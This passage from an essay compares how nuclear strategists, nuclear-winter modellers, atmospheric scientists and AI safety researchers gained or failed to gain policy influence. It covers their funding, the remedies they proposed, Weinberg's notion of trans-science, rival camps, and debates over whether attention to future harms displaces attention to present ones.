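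Nuclear-winter modellers had funders but no customer of this kind. In the 1980s their money came from bodies such as the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Agency. Scouras and colleagues found that foundations and campaigning groups have provided most of the funding in recent years. They think official interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended and a large nuclear war seemed unlikely. But they also see a problem with this explanation, because official interest has barely recovered even though growing arsenals in Asia and Russia's invasion of Ukraine have revived the fear of nuclear war.

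According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, many foundation-funded projects on nuclear risk had minimal impact on the policies of nuclear-armed states. The Ford Foundation saw few opportunities for major policy change as early as the 1990s, and the MacArthur Foundation has left the field more recently. This suggests that experts have more influence when their sponsor also makes the decisions, though governments might have rejected the same advice whoever had paid for it.

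A sponsor can also influence what experts study. Eden, in *Whole World on Fire*, found that civilian experts had reinforced the Air Force's neglect of fire damage. A hostile review in Physics Today, also titled *Whole World on Fire*, accused Eden of having no explanation except conspiracy. The accusation seems unfair, because habits and budgets can produce such neglect without anyone hiding anything. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas investigated a more direct pressure, the money that foreign policy think tanks receive from nuclear contractors and from governments that rely on deterrence. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) quotes their conclusion that readers should be alert to conflicts of interest in nuclear policy analysis.

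### A remedy the sponsor already wanted

RAND asked the Air Force to protect its bombers, while Sagan (1983) wanted governments to cut their strategic arsenals to "a small percentage" of their size. When the Pentagon accepted in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, Representative Timothy Wirth drew the same conclusion as Sagan, saying in a news clip reproduced by Retro Report that "we should build less."

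The Reagan administration used the theory of nuclear winter to support its existing policies. According to Malhotra and Jaworek, the Pentagon's 1986 report presented the planned missile shield as an answer to nuclear winter, because the shield would ideally destroy enough missiles in flight to prevent it. In a summary of his research posted by Zeringue (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash wrote that nuclear winter "was co-opted". This is good evidence that the proposed remedy affected whether forecasters shaped policy, since officials accepted the danger, at least in public, but rejected the policy that the scientists drew from it.

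Officials may dislike a proposed remedy even when it is inexpensive. J. J. Gertler's proposals at RAND, such as not striking cities, would have left most of the arsenal in place. But some officials thought existing plans already limited unwanted damage, and others were unsure how new targets would affect deterrence. Gertler's analysis also had awkward implications for NATO. If British or French weapons alone could cause a nuclear winter, Europeans might decide they no longer needed American ones.

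Atmospheric scientists' warnings about ozone loss and climate change provide a better comparison, because both went to many of the same governments. The United States banned CFC sprays on the basis of a projection alone, but manufacturers already had substitutes. The physical case for limiting carbon dioxide was at least as good in 1992, but limiting it meant burning less coal and oil, and governments agreed to no fixed cuts.

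Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, objects to historians who dismiss the theory of nuclear winter as a political movement, and argues that the theory influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons and resonated in the Soviet Union. That may well be true even if the theory never altered a target list, because a debate is much easier to change than a war plan.

### Secrets, rivals and shocks

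Many strategists had access to classified information, so they could recommend specific changes to particular bases. University scientists who studied nuclear winter did not know the real targets, so officials could always answer that the actual plans would burn fewer cities. But access to secret information did not guarantee influence. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory supported the main findings of 1983, and Gertler worked at RAND, yet they had no more visible effect on the war plans than Sagan did.

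The modellers also faced a prominent rival in Edward Teller, who was invited to speak at conferences in Erice, Sicily. The Pentagon's 1986 report drew on these talks and on an article in which Teller called the findings "speculative". Sagan replied that Teller's claims had "no quantitative foundation". The dispute gave officials a respectable reason to leave policy unchanged, but it probably did not cause their decision, because the Pentagon had already told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter required no change.

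Some experts benefit from a shock. The ozone hole appeared while governments were discussing CFCs, and Sputnik seemed to confirm warnings about Soviet missiles. The Kuwait oil fires hurt the nuclear-winter modellers' credibility, but came six years too late to affect the Pentagon's decision. A shock can change policy without being good evidence. In 1976, the deaths in Philadelphia helped the swine flu programme through Congress, although swine flu had not caused them.

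### Weinberg's trans-science

Politics has more influence when experts cannot settle a question. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term *trans-scientific* for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

One of Weinberg's examples was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly limit at the time, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg calculated that an experiment would need 8 billion mice to detect this with 95 per cent confidence. The number of mice needed falls with the square of the dose, so an experiment with a dose 30 times as large would need roughly 9 million. But that experiment would not show whether the effect was still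 proportional at the lower dose.

Another example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can test the parts of a reactor, combine the failure rates and estimate the chance of an accident at, say, one in 10 million a year. To check this directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, if the estimate was exactly right, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no accident. Engineers also cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

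Weinberg's trans-scientific questions also included questions about individuals' behaviour, such as what the Soviet leader would do in the Cuban missile crisis, and questions of value, such as which research deserves funding. The strategists' main question was trans-scientific by this definition.

Harvey Brooks, an American physicist, replied in a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science* that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Ozone research supports this distinction. In 1972 Weinberg thought the effect of supersonic aircraft exhaust on the ozone layer was still partly trans-scientific. Fifteen years later, research aircraft could measure the chemistry of ozone loss directly, though chlorine caused that loss, not aircraft exhaust. Researchers had no comparable way to measure how a president would decide in a nuclear war.

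Weinberg wanted scientists to say where science ended, and admitted that people with a position to protect would find this hard. He noticed that unlikely accidents seemed more plausible once the public discussed them, and that American reactors ended up with many safety systems. He thought this was an advantage on the whole. Soviet pressurised water reactors, by contrast, had no containment shells until shortly before he wrote. So warnings about an accident that had not happened could change how engineers built reactors, at least where a licensing board could refuse a permit. No state AI law passed so far gives anyone similar power over frontier models.

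Trans-science only partly explains why some forecasters shaped policy and others did not, because politics also affects decisions on questions that science can answer. Governments were slow to act on smoking, for example, where the evidence was strong but the remedy hurt a large industry.

### How AI safety researchers gained influence

Ahmed and colleagues' *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) is the fullest study of how AI safety researchers organise themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, a study of a group's practices and beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one epistemic community.

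These activities reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from the same network and take a job at an AI company, then post research back to the forum. Members of the network who move into companies, universities and policy organisations bring its ideas with them. The network relies heavily on trust and reputation, which helps it act quickly but could also lead its members to make the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided some of academia's problems, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building their own institutions outside universities.

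This method is good for showing how people and ideas circulate. It can't show how much the community changed any decision, because Ahmed and colleagues did not trace a law from proposal to vote or study rival groups in depth. Their evidence is clearer for shared values and ways of working than for the shared causal beliefs that Haas required.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a rough test of how much one sponsor mattered to AI safety. The exchange's Future Fund, which had been giving large sums to the field, closed. Less than a year later, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The test was rough because other donors remained and ChatGPT was released the same month FTX failed. ChatGPT's release was a shock because it showed what AI could do, although it did not show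 that AI had caused a disaster.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. It also mentions that the foundation's programme placed a fellow in 2022 with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but the paper does not identify a decision that the fellow changed.

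The remedy that forecasters proposed seems to have mattered at least as much as their access to policymakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, helped draft SB 1047. The governor vetoed that bill but signed its milder successor. Loi and colleagues argue that companies find talk of extinction convenient because it does not threaten their present business. That may be true when the proposed remedy is research grants, but Google opposed SB 1047.

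AI safety researchers also have rivals whose aims conflict with each other. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned of extinction and wanted development halted or strictly controlled. The investor Marc Andreessen treated regulation as an obstacle to progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wanted technology to be accountable to marginalised communities. Opponents of regulation only have to block a bill, so they do not need to agree with the other critics. Safety and ethics researchers might support some of the same laws, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped more than 6,000 papers and found that the two groups work largely separately.

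| | Epidemiologists | Ozone and climate scientists | Nuclear strategists | Nuclear-winter modellers | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm occurred? | Yes for smoking and Covid-19, no for the 1976 pandemic | Not at first, partly since | No | No | Lesser harms have, lasting loss of control has not |
| Has anyone measured the steps? | Mostly | Mostly | Weapons yes, leaders' choices no | Cooling fairly well, city fires poorly | Some model behaviour, not the path to catastrophe |
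| Can anyone score the forecasts early? | Often within weeks | Yes, over decades | Missile numbers yes, war no | Only for single steps | Capabilities yes, catastrophe no |
| Would prevention destroy the test? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Main sponsor | Governments | Governments | US military | Government at first, later foundations | Foundations, AI companies, some governments |
| Remedy | Less smoking, vaccination, lockdown | Replace CFCs, burn less fossil fuel | Protect forces that can retaliate | Cut arsenals, avoid cities | Research, testing, disclosure, limits on releases |
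| Policy result | Slow tobacco control, fast epidemic measures | Strong ozone treaty, weak climate convention | New doctrine and a missile treaty, little change to war plans | Hearings, and a ban treaty without nuclear states | Disclosure laws, no state veto over releases |

Five communities are too few to show which explanation matters most, especially since sponsors tend to choose experts whose remedies they like. Comparisons within a single field are more informative. Those between the ozone and climate treaties and between the two California bills suggest that governments act more readily when the remedy is cheap and the affected industry can tolerate it.

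### The case that AI safety is unusual

There are still serious reasons to think the influence of AI safety researchers is anomalous. They do not agree on how a catastrophe would happen, much of their funding comes from philanthropists and AI companies, and some of them build the systems they warn about.

The disagreement about causes is the most serious of these points. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found the debate fragmented, with many bold and often unsubstantiated claims. Some papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, which is hard to test and which many AI safety researchers do not think the danger requires. But the review left out the preprints and forum posts where much of the field's work appears, and it predates the 2026 experiments on reward-seeking.

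The strategists did not agree on a causal model of nuclear war either. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built rival games that ended in opposite ways, and the Air Force kept paying both groups, so experts can have influence without agreeing. But the strategists did agree on what a bomb would do to an airfield, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the most dangerous step would happen at all.

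Private funding has clearer precedents. When RAND became independent in 1948, the Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. Foundations later supported much of the research on arms control, and weapons contractors have funded think tanks that write about nuclear policy. The extent to which governments rely on AI companies for evidence seems newer. The Air Force owned the bombers that RAND studied and could check RAND's figures, while a state legislator has no comparable access to a frontier model.

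Experts have warned about their own inventions before. Early in the atomic bomb project, Teller raised the possibility that an explosion's heat might ignite nitrogen in the air and set off a chain reaction around the planet. Physicists could calculate whether this would happen, and concluded that it would not. Later, scientists at the weapons laboratories both designed bombs and studied their effects on the climate. But they worked for a government that had decided to build the weapons. AI companies choose what to build and sell, so their researchers' warnings can conflict with the companies' revenue or advertise the product's power.

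### Do projected harms displace present ones?

Many critics object less to the evidence for future harms than to what attention to those harms displaces. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) quotes Vice President Kamala Harris at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" serve particular commercial and political interests and close off a wider debate about safety.

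Loi and colleagues describe how concern about extinction might displace concern about present harms. Suppose that one programme cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million and another is certain to save 100,000 people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the first programme saves an expected 8,000 lives, far fewer than the second. If 10 trillion future people count as well, the first saves an expected 10 million lives, far more than the second. The displacement in this invented example comes from counting very large future populations, not from worrying about AI as such. Someone who fears that AI will kill people alive today can compare that risk with present harms on equal terms.

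The argument shows how a donor might rank causes, but not that governments have neglected anyone as a result. Loi and colleagues give evidence of spending and staffing but do not estimate what the donors would otherwise have funded. If effective altruists stopped giving to AI research, they might well fund malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software.

There is better evidence that the public debate does not reflect what most AI researchers worry about. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey from the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation.

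These figures have three limitations. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses analysed came from only about 4 per cent of those invited. Respondents were asked for a single worry, so someone who gave extinction a 5 per cent chance might still have answered "misinformation". The survey also took place two years before AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

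O'Donovan and colleagues also found some evidence that warnings of extinction, which were in the news in 2023, had not displaced public concern about other harms. In a survey that year, members of the British public chose the same three leading harms as the researchers did: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Governments have also acted on present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and disruption at work as well as biological weapons. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present harms with informing the European Union's AI Act, a far broader law than any American state's disclosure rules for frontier models. The Act is hard to reconcile with the claim by Loi and colleagues that genuine dialogue between the two camps is impossible while longtermist methods dominate, because European legislators regulated present harms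 in the same years that extinction warnings reached their parliament. Concern about future harms could still have displaced work on present ones elsewhere, such as in research funding.
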